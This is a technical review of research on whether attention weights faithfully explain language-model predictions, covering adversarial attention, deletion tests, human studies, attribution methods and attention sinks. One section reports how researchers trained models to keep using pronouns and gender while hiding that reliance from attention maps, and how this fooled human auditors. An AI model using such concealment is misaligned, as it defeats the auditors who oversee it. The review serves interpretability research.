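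Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on LSTM classifiers, using six of Jain and Wallace's datasets. One test compared ordinary models with models trained to give every word equal weight. With equal weights, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, from 0.938 to 0.899 on a task about types of anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets and on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They dropped the news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of these, a set of newsgroup posts, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

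Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary without an adversarial search by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly varied between models on SST, but they varied considerably on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. An adversarial search's success in changing the weights on those summaries is therefore less impressive.

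They tested whether the weights contain anything useful by imposing them on a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The table gives this model's F1 scores with different sets of weights.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
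| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights capture some measure of word importance that does not depend on the particular model. This is good evidence that attention tends to be higher on informative words, but weaker evidence about why the LSTM made its predictions. The LSTM processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so they could already encode part of its prediction.

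The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its training loss for each input was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, KL another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. On IMDB, an adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615, not far below the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. On SST, the weights could move almost as far at little cost. The diabetes task resisted more. F1 stayed at 0.775 up to a JSD of 0.409 but dropped to 0.690 at 0.646, which is worse than using equal weights.

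The adversaries exist, but they are harder to find than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. The last row of the table shows that their weights are poor guides to which words are informative, except on the anemia task, where the adversary stayed closer to the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a reason not to treat the original and adversarial weights as equally good explanations. The results also show that an LSTM can classify film reviews accurately while attending to words that carry little information on their own, so a model's accuracy does not guarantee that its attention map is informative.

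### Which of the original inferences survive

Jain and Wallace's boldest inference was that if very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights cannot explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right to reject this, because attention might give one of several possible explanations. For example, a film review may contain several favourable passages, any of which could explain a positive prediction. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection, and had also admitted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. They argued that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations. That is a reasonable standard, but highlighting only one of them does not make that explanation wrong.

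The experiments still support the narrower claim that one cannot conclude that a model made a prediction *because* it attended in a particular way. The trained adversaries strengthen this claim by countering the objection that no real model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that researchers who want one true, faithful account from attention should pause.

How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only needs to be plausible, it doesn't matter that alternatives exist, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible. But claim (a), that high attention shows which inputs caused the prediction, is about faithfulness. The weak correlations and late changes of decision are still evidence against that claim in recurrent models, and the reply doesn't change this.

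### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could train a model to use certain words while appearing to ignore them. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words that the model should appear not to use. The penalty is close to zero when these words receive almost no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%.

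In one task, the model had to identify the gender of a Wikipedia biography's subject, which Pruthi and colleagues had labelled using only the pronouns. BERT's accuracy was 72.8% without the pronouns and 100% with them. When the pronouns were included, they received 80.8% of the classification token's attention, averaged over heads. After training with the penalty on attention to the pronouns, that share fell below 0.001%, while accuracy was still 99.9%. An auditor might inspect the heads one by one instead of averaging, so they also tried penalising the highest share in any head, which worked just as well.

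When Pruthi and colleagues joined each film review to an unrelated sentence and penalised attention to the review, a recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT still got more than 90% right. They suspect that the smaller models had too few parameters to classify the reviews while keeping attention off them.

Models that gave pronouns almost no attention still used them to classify biographies, in two ways. A recurrent network can move the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. With the remaining attention to pronouns set to zero, the recurrent model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, while a simpler model with no such route dropped to about 50%. The simpler model had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so they contributed enough even when multiplied by a tiny attention weight. An attention map shows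 neither method, though a measure that includes the length of the value vectors could reveal the second.

The penalty also worked on models that generate sequences. In a task of copying words in reverse order, attention to the word being copied fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 99.8%. English-to-German translation was more sensitive. Cutting attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 23.7, and cutting it to 1.1% lowered BLEU to 20.6.

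Three graduate students then looked at predictions from models that classified people as surgeons or physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had chosen the training data so that gender helped with the task, and all the models relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention highlighted, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They still gave the manipulated highlights an average of 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, against 3.00 for the originals. Highlights from a Wiegreffe and Pinter adversary scored only 1.00, because that model tended to put all its attention on one uninformative word. The sample was only three people, but they agreed almost perfectly.

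The experiment rules out attention maps as evidence in an audit when the developer has a motive to mislead. It does not show that ordinary training produces the same mismatch, but *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) provides some evidence that it can. They studied problems in which the correct label depends on only a small part of the input, and found that training sometimes produces accurate models whose attention does not identify that part. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer items helped.

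### Why the task matters

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought that the 2019 dispute relied too much on classifiers that read a single text. They made the attention weights equal or random, or shuffled them, in three groups of tasks: classifying one text, comparing two texts, and translation. The table gives some of their results for recurrent models. The last three columns show the change from the score with learned weights.

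| Task | Score with learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (accuracy) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI, inference between sentences (accuracy) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN, questions about news (accuracy) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
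| Multi30k, translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Vashishth and colleagues argue that the contrast arises because, when a task has only one text, the attention layer acts as a gate, scaling each item up or down according to the input alone. They conclude that the attention weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction, but that the weights in the other tasks do.

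The architecture of the two-text models suggests a simpler explanation. Their final classifier receives only a weighted sum of vectors from one text, and the other text affects the result only by helping to set the weights. Making the weights equal leaves the classifier with no information about the other text, so accuracy on SNLI drops to about 34%, which is what guessing among three answers would give. The weights are certainly necessary in these models, but this does not show that the word with the highest weight is the reason for the answer. On the CNN questions, Jain and Wallace had found an average correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients, lower than on film reviews.

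The translation results do not have this problem, because the decoder also keeps its own running state and receives the previous word. They show more convincingly that the distribution of attention weights can matter a great deal.

The table also shows a limit of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. A model trained with equal weights on IMDB lost less than a point, but a model trained with ordinary attention lost more than six when Vashishth and colleagues made its weights equal after training. A particular trained model may rely on attention even if the task doesn't require it. To learn about that model, one has to change its attention weights without retraining it.

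Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. When the weights were shuffled, people judged these words irrelevant for 88% of IMDB reviews, yet the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly. On a question-answering task with short artificial stories, the model got only 24% right after shuffling. Whether the highest-weighted words seem relevant is therefore weak evidence of whether a prediction depends on that weighting, at least in the single-text classifier.

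They repeated the shuffling on BERT and on a transformer for translation. Performance fell substantially in all three groups of tasks, including the classification of single texts. This differs from the result for the recurrent classifiers, so one cannot assume that a transformer's weights are dispensable. But shuffling the weights in many layers also gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. The drop in performance shows that the model needs properly arranged attention, but it does not show that the weights rank the input words by importance.

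### Fixed attention in pretrained transformers

A gentler change is to replace each head's attention with its average over many texts, so that the head uses the same pattern for every input. Position 5 might then always give 30% of its attention to position 4, whatever the words are. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this to three pretrained encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in versions with 12 and 24 layers. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six tasks.

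Fixing every head in this way lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original model. Fixing half of the heads usually made little difference and sometimes improved the score. The drop from fixing every head varied widely between tasks, as the results for the smaller RoBERTa show.

| Task | Original attention | Fixed average attention | Heads set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
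| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Judging grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

To find names, the model needs to combine information from different positions, since its score collapses when the heads output nothing. But the attention weights hardly need to change from sentence to sentence. About 90% of the average maps showed a diagonal pattern, with positions attending mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of heads put most of their weight on special marker tokens. Judging grammar depends much more on weights that vary with the sentence.

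If a head's attention map can stay the same for every input without affecting the result, its map for one input does not explain why the model labeled that input differently from another. Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations drawn from attention maps may not be crucial to these models' success.

The 8% figure may understate how much attention matters, because the small classifier learned from the altered model's vectors and could compensate for some of the damage. A similar score also doesn't mean that the model classified the same inputs correctly for the same reasons. The models that originally performed best lost the most, which suggests that stronger models make more use of attention that varies with the input.

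Scores fell further on predicting hidden words, the task on which these models were originally trained. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models had specialised in that task and could not adapt to the change. As evidence, they show that ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task, lost less, although it was also much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with. Alternatively, predicting a word may require more attention to the particular sentence than sorting reviews does. If so, the small losses on classification are a poor guide to how much language models that predict words would lose.

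### How far the results carry over to current language models

Most of the models in this dispute are small and old. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used classifiers with one or two attention layers, most of them recurrent. The largest models that Hassid and colleagues tested had 24 layers with 16 heads each. None of the experiments used a large decoder like those behind today's chat systems. The methods can be applied to such models, but there is no good reason to expect the percentages to be similar. Many later studies of transformers intervene on whole heads instead of individual weights, and Kadem and Zheng attribute that shift partly to this dispute.

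*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why a language model told not to use a certain word sometimes uses it anyway. In the cases where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the paper compared attention at the moment of decision between failures and successes, without changing the attention weights. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both.

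Attention was almost the same for the opposite outcomes. This fits the older finding that attention can be a poor guide to what determines an output, but the result is observational and does not replicate the experiments that altered weights. The paper describes attention as a signal of where information is routed, not of how the model uses it. It also averaged attention over all the heads, which could hide a difference in only a few of them.

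## Comparisons with gradients, deletion tests and human judgement

Changing the attention weights shows how far a prediction depends on them, but most people who use attention maps want to know whether the highlighted words mattered. Researchers check this by comparing the weights with a separate measure of importance, such as gradients, the effect of deleting words, or human judgement. Jain and Wallace's weak correlations came from comparisons of this kind. A poor match can result from flaws in the measure as well as in attention, so each measure needs as much scrutiny as the weights.

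### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two deletion tests that many later studies use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

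where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model sees only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because they are enough on their own.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "A dull, lifeless film with a good cast" is a negative review, and an explanation highlights "dull" and "lifeless". If confidence drops to 20% without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.70. If confidence is 88% with those words alone, sufficiency is 0.02. Now suppose the explanation highlights only "dull". Confidence might still be 85% without it, because "lifeless" remains, so comprehensiveness would be only 0.05. "Dull" alone might give 86%, for a sufficiency of 0.04. An explanation that highlights only one of several adequate reasons therefore passes the sufficiency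 test but fails the comprehensiveness test. Jain and Wallace, who wanted a model to highlight all the plausible reasons, were in effect asking for comprehensiveness.

Attention gives every word a weight instead of selecting a few, so testers usually take the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

The main weakness of both tests is that they give the model inputs unlike its training data. "A film with a good cast" is ordinary English, but keeping only the top-ranked 10% of words in a long review leaves a disconnected string. If the model's confidence drops on such a text, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual input. An explanation can also score higher on comprehensiveness by highlighting words whose removal breaks the grammar.

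Retraining the model on shortened texts would make them familiar, but the test would then measure a different model. Another option is to delete words in several ways and average the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, cut the words out, blocked attention to them, or replaced them with a mask token. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one method, though all three can produce unusual inputs. Comparing two explanations of the same model is safer than reading either score on its own, but the comparison can still mislead because the two explanations delete different words.

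### Whether a word argued for or against the output

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction. Liu and colleagues measured how often this misleads by removing the token with the largest score and checking whether the model's confidence in its prediction moved in the direction that the score's sign implies. A token with a positive score counts as a violation if removing it makes the model more confident.

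In the one-layer classifier example, the model's score for the review was positive, and among "film", "charming" and "dull", "film" had the highest attention weight. But removing "film" would raise the score, so raw attention fails the test. Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight (which is $c_t$ in this model) ranks "dull" first, with a value of −0.08. Removing "dull" would also raise the score, as the minus sign implies, so the combined measure passes.

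Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. They also multiplied attention by only the gradient's size or only its sign to find out why the gradient helps. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation.

| Score for each token | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
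| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

They attribute the failures of raw attention mainly to the missing sign, but the third row suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Scores in that row are never negative either, yet they produce far fewer violations than raw attention. The improvement must come from ranking a token that supports the prediction first, which raw attention often fails to do.

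The test counts a violation whether removing the top token raises the model's confidence by 0.001 or by 0.5, so some of the 31% may be words that hardly affected the prediction. Ranking such a word first is still a fault in an explanation, but a milder one than presenting evidence against the prediction as evidence for it.

The usual deletion tests can also miss violations. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% but matched or beat attention times gradient on sufficiency. Liu and colleagues suggest that tests covering a large share of the tokens hide a mistake about the top-ranked one. Norm-weighted attention did about as badly as raw attention, since norms, like attention weights, are never negative. Contribution weights do have a sign, but it refers to one head's output, not to the prediction.

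Violations became more common as the networks got deeper, for almost every method. The only transformers in the study answered questions about images, so the percentages for reviews and news come from simpler networks and may make attention look more reliable than it is in a language model with dozens of layers.

### What people make of the maps

Asking people whether a map makes sense measures plausibility. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) compared plausibility directly with faithfulness. Their model, an LSTM with an attention layer, reads a sentence and classifies how one party feels about or affects another. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, such as "hurt" in a sentence about a policy that will hurt Medicare. Zhong and colleagues added a training loss term that penalised the model when its attention differed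 from these marks. Accuracy and F-scores rose by about 5 to 8 points.

Zhong and colleagues showed crowd workers attention maps from the model with and without this training, using MPQA, a set of news texts annotated for opinions. In about 700 judgements, the workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, with no preference in the rest. To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked one word at a time to find the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, starting from the highest attention weight, to reach that word. The average was 17 with trained attention, so the maps the workers preferred were a poor guide to what the model relied on.

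The same training made attention much more faithful on the second dataset, GFBF, which has sentences about who helps or harms whom. For correct predictions, the number of words to check fell from about 8.5 to 2.0, and 100 annotated examples were enough for nearly all of that improvement. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference between the datasets. People marked fewer than two words on average in GFBF but longer phrases in MPQA, including words that the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Plausibility improved on both datasets, so measuring it alone would not have shown which model had the faithful attention.

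Their claim that attention on MPQA was worse than random is less secure. They found that 69% of the attention weight was on words with higher weights than the most influential one, and compared this with the 50% expected if a reader checked the words in random order. But the share would also exceed 50% if the weights were unrelated to influence and concentrated on a few words. The 69% figure shows that attention was uninformative about the most influential word, not that it systematically gave that word low weight.

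Researchers can also ask people to use a map instead of judging it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, did this with 180 people who had no background in the field. Their model was VGG-16, a convolutional network that classified photographs of birds. The paper's "attention" explanations were heat maps from five attribution methods, including LIME and gradient methods, not attention weights. Five groups each saw one kind of heat map, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the model's predictions. Everyone then guessed which images the model would classify correctly.

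The groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation. Explanations that named influential concepts, such as stripes, or showed what would have to change for a different answer did significantly better than the heat maps. In a further test, heat maps did not help people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. It casts doubt on the heat map as a format, including heat maps from methods designed to find influential inputs. An attention map uses the same format, so even a perfectly faithful one might not help people predict a model's mistakes.

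### Methods built for the purpose

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone looking for influential inputs should start with attention. They observe that papers in the dispute often leave unstated who an explanation is for and what it should reveal. The implied goal is usually to show a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, and methods for that already exist. These include gradients, occlusion (deleting inputs) and relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

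Bastings and Filippova argue that these methods take account of the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes a single step, applied to vectors that already mix information from different tokens. They don't object to studying attention in order to understand attention itself. Their argument is against claim (a), that high attention shows which inputs caused the prediction, and doesn't challenge claims (b) and (c).

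This criticism of raw attention weights seems right. The best reply is that a method designed for a purpose can still serve it badly. Liu and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and found a violation rate of 4% on one model and 23% on another. A plain gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be close to zero even when removing the word would change the answer. Occlusion measures the effect of removal directly, but the model has to run again for every deletion and may receive inputs unlike its training data.

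Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes them. If they contain enough information about influence, someone could use them to build a method designed to measure it.

### Learning which heads to trust

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present AT2, a method that estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a language model's response. Each part, or source, can be a single token or a whole sentence. They noticed that heads differ greatly in how useful their attention maps are. When a model answered a question about the distances of a player's field goals, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

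AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient. Let $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $i$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The influence score of the source is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Suppose one sentence receives 0.3 from the first of two heads and 0.1 from the second, while another sentence receives 0.1 and 0.5. A plain average ranks the second sentence higher, by 0.3 to 0.2. If the heads have coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the scores become 0.31 and 0.15, and the first sentence ranks higher.

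Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients using ablations. They ablated each of 2,000 training examples 32 times, removing each source with a probability of one half, and recorded how probable the original response still was each time. They then chose the coefficients that made the total score of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of that probability. The coefficients stay fixed for every new prompt.

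"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on news summarisation and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on tracing a small DeepSeek reasoning model's answers back to its written reasoning. One measure of accuracy was comprehensiveness, the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat a plain average of attention over heads and the size of the gradient. It performed about as well as direct ablation, which fits new scores to fresh ablations for every response.

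The difference in cost is large:

| Method | Cost of each new attribution | Cost in advance |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes |
| Size of gradient | At least one backward pass | None |
| Direct ablation, for similar accuracy | At least 32 forward passes | None |

A forward pass is one run of the model, and a backward pass is the extra computation needed to get gradients. At these rates, AT2 requires less total computation than direct ablation after roughly 2,000 attributions. The coefficients seem to transfer, since fitting them on a general set of instructions worked about as well as fitting them on the task.

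Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard less important passages before asking the model the same question again. This improved its answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two relevant passages mixed in with several distracting ones. The improvement was larger than from selecting passages by average attention or by direct ablation with 32 runs.

This is the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about influence in current types of language model, but it has limits. The size of the gradient is a crude baseline, so beating it doesn't show that AT2 would beat more refined gradient methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a source by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer, so it is not surprising that attention weights help predict the effect. Measuring accuracy on new examples rules out memorisation, but it doesn't solve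 the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

AT2 also inherits part of the polarity problem. When "cat" and "dog" are both plausible outputs, a model is likely to attend to words relevant to both, although it produces only one. A head's coefficient can be negative, but it applies to everything the head attends to, so it cannot distinguish a word that favoured "cat" from one that favoured "dog". Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes attention an imperfect proxy, and that their scores leave out interactions between tokens.

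The success of AT2 doesn't justify the ordinary use of attention maps, because a plain average of the same weights did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. There is also no general rule about which heads to trust, since AT2's largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of the other two models. Someone looking at a single map can't tell how much to trust it without ablations on that model. To that extent the result supports Bastings and Filippova, because attention became a good guide to influence only after it was fitted to a measure of influence.

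*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For each stretch of reasoning and each region of the image, it records the average attention from every head, giving 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It uses these numbers to predict the effect of ablating the region. The training examples come only from cases where the model answered correctly. This is questionable if the purpose is debugging, since users most need to know what a model relied on when it was wrong.

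### Predicting false answers from attention

Attention can also help predict whether an answer is true. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) presents SinkProbe, which detects hallucinations, or fluent statements that are false or unsupported. For every token in every head, SinkProbe computes a sink score, the average attention the token receives from later positions. It keeps the highest few scores from each head, ignoring which tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a logistic regression trained on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated.

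Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of factual questions and mathematical problems. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SinkProbe scored between 0.757 and 0.896 and beat six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

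SinkProbe's lead was under 2% in 21 of those 23 cases, often smaller than the variation between data splits. Several attention-based detectors, including SinkProbe, do far better than chance, and this result is more robust. "Hallucinated" here covers any answer that disagrees with the reference answer, including arithmetic errors, so the detector may respond partly to how hard a question is.

The sink scores come only from attention weights, but Binkowski and colleagues argue that the useful ones belong to tokens with unusually long value vectors. They compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers at the tokens that most influenced the detector. In the middle layers of a small Llama model, the difference in length peaked where the detector relied most on the sink scores. The evidence is indirect because a long output can also come from other tokens whose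 value vectors point in the same direction. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and Binkowski and colleagues say it does not establish causation.

A quantity can predict an outcome without helping to cause it. SinkProbe works as long as sink scores differ between correct and false answers. Its ROC-AUC would be the same whether concentrated attention caused the errors, whatever caused the errors also changed the attention, or hard questions led to both.

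AT2 is closer to an explanation because it predicts how the response would change if a given source were removed. The causal evidence still comes from the ablations, and the attention weights are used to estimate their effects with less compute. The corresponding experiment for SinkProbe would be to suppress the sinks, perhaps by ablating heads, and see whether the model hallucinates less. Binkowski and colleagues propose this as future work.

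## Tokens that receive much attention and contribute little

SinkProbe draws its signal from attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than any other. Most language models have one, usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that about 78% of the heads in LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. In that model, the first token is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, which contains nothing from the text. If the attention maps are taken at face value, the model is focusing mostly on this marker.

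Barbero and colleagues credit the term "attention sink" to Xiao and colleagues, who found that a model with sliding-window attention works much better if it can still attend to such tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark and colleagues, 2019) had already described heads in BERT that attend to separator tokens, which mark the ends of text segments, when the pattern they normally respond to is absent. This behavior probably accounts for many of the heads that Hassid and colleagues found to put most of their weight on special markers.

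### Measuring a sink

The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, it averages the attention weight that all positions give to the first token, then counts the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A^{(\ell,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\right]$$

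$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $T$ the number of tokens. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3. Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 to compare three sizes of LLaMA 3.1 on 170 prompts.

| Model | Heads | Sink rate at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
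| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The result depends heavily on the threshold, and also on the length of the texts. For the 8B model, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7% at a threshold of 0.3, about twice the figure in the table, though it used different texts, of at most 64 tokens. If a decoder head spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives a weight of 1 from the first position, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third, and so on. Over 16 tokens these weights average 0.21, so a head with no preference would count as having a sink at a threshold of 0.2. Over 64 tokens the average is only 0.07. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) warns about this and suggests that future measures should take length into account.

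Sinks are nonetheless not an artefact of the measure. Gu and colleagues found them in both small and large models, and even on random token sequences. They develop during training, once a model has learned effectively from enough data, and are less pronounced when the learning rate is low.

### Why softmax invites sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, even when the head has nothing to respond to. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. At most positions the previous token is something else, but the head must still attend to at least one token.

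If ten ordinary tokens all have a score of 0, softmax gives each a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Training could shrink the head's output matrix to prevent this, but then the head would also write very little when an apostrophe did appear.

A sink solves the problem. If the head can also attend to a first token with a score of 5 and a value vector close to zero, that token gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or about 0.94. This leaves about 0.006 for each of the other ten, so the head writes about 6% of what it wrote before. If one of the ten is an apostrophe with a score of 9, the apostrophe gets a weight of 0.98 and the head passes on its value vector almost in full. The sink's score therefore works as a threshold that other tokens have to exceed.

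The Gemma head fits this description. It attends sharply to the apostrophe when there is one and to the BOS token otherwise. The BOS token had the shortest value vector of those Barbero and colleagues plotted, and the apostrophe had the longest.

Any token with a high score and a short value vector could receive much attention while contributing little, but the first token is well suited to this in a decoder because every position can attend to it. In LLaMA 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is also unusually short. The token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens.

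Gu and colleagues also tested whether sinks arise because the weights must sum to 1. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters in which a sigmoid function sets each weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, and no sinks appeared. They conclude that sinks stem at least partly from softmax. The "at least partly" seems right, because softmax explains why a head's spare attention has to go somewhere but not how a model directs so much of it to the first token.

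### Position or identity

The first token could attract attention because of what it is or where it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated these explanations in the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, so they could change either one alone. They ran the model on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and code, and averaged the attention weight on the first position over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

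| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 0.283 |

So the sink in GPT-2 depends on position and hardly at all on the token. The last two rows help explain why. GPT-2 adds a constant vector, the query bias, to every query in a head. The dot product of that bias with a token's key raises or lowers the token's score by the same amount for every attending position. The first feed-forward layer turns the first position vector into one with a few enormous entries, known as massive activations, and these produce a key that aligns with the query bias. This greatly raises the first position's score for every attending position.

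Most newer models cannot work this way because they have no query bias or learned position vectors. Many use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that RoPE favours the first token because its angle is zero. This is doubtful because the rotations affect the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their angles. Shifting every position by the same amount would therefore leave all the scores unchanged, even though the first token's angle would no longer be zero.

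Kiya and colleagues tested whether the first token's zero rotation angle matters by giving its key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. They did this in five models, without the BOS token. The sink rate fell from 0.931 to 0.927 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.817 to 0.793 in Qwen2 7B. It rose in two of the other models. The test changed only the key, so it does not rule out every contribution from RoPE, but the zero angle does not seem to matter much.

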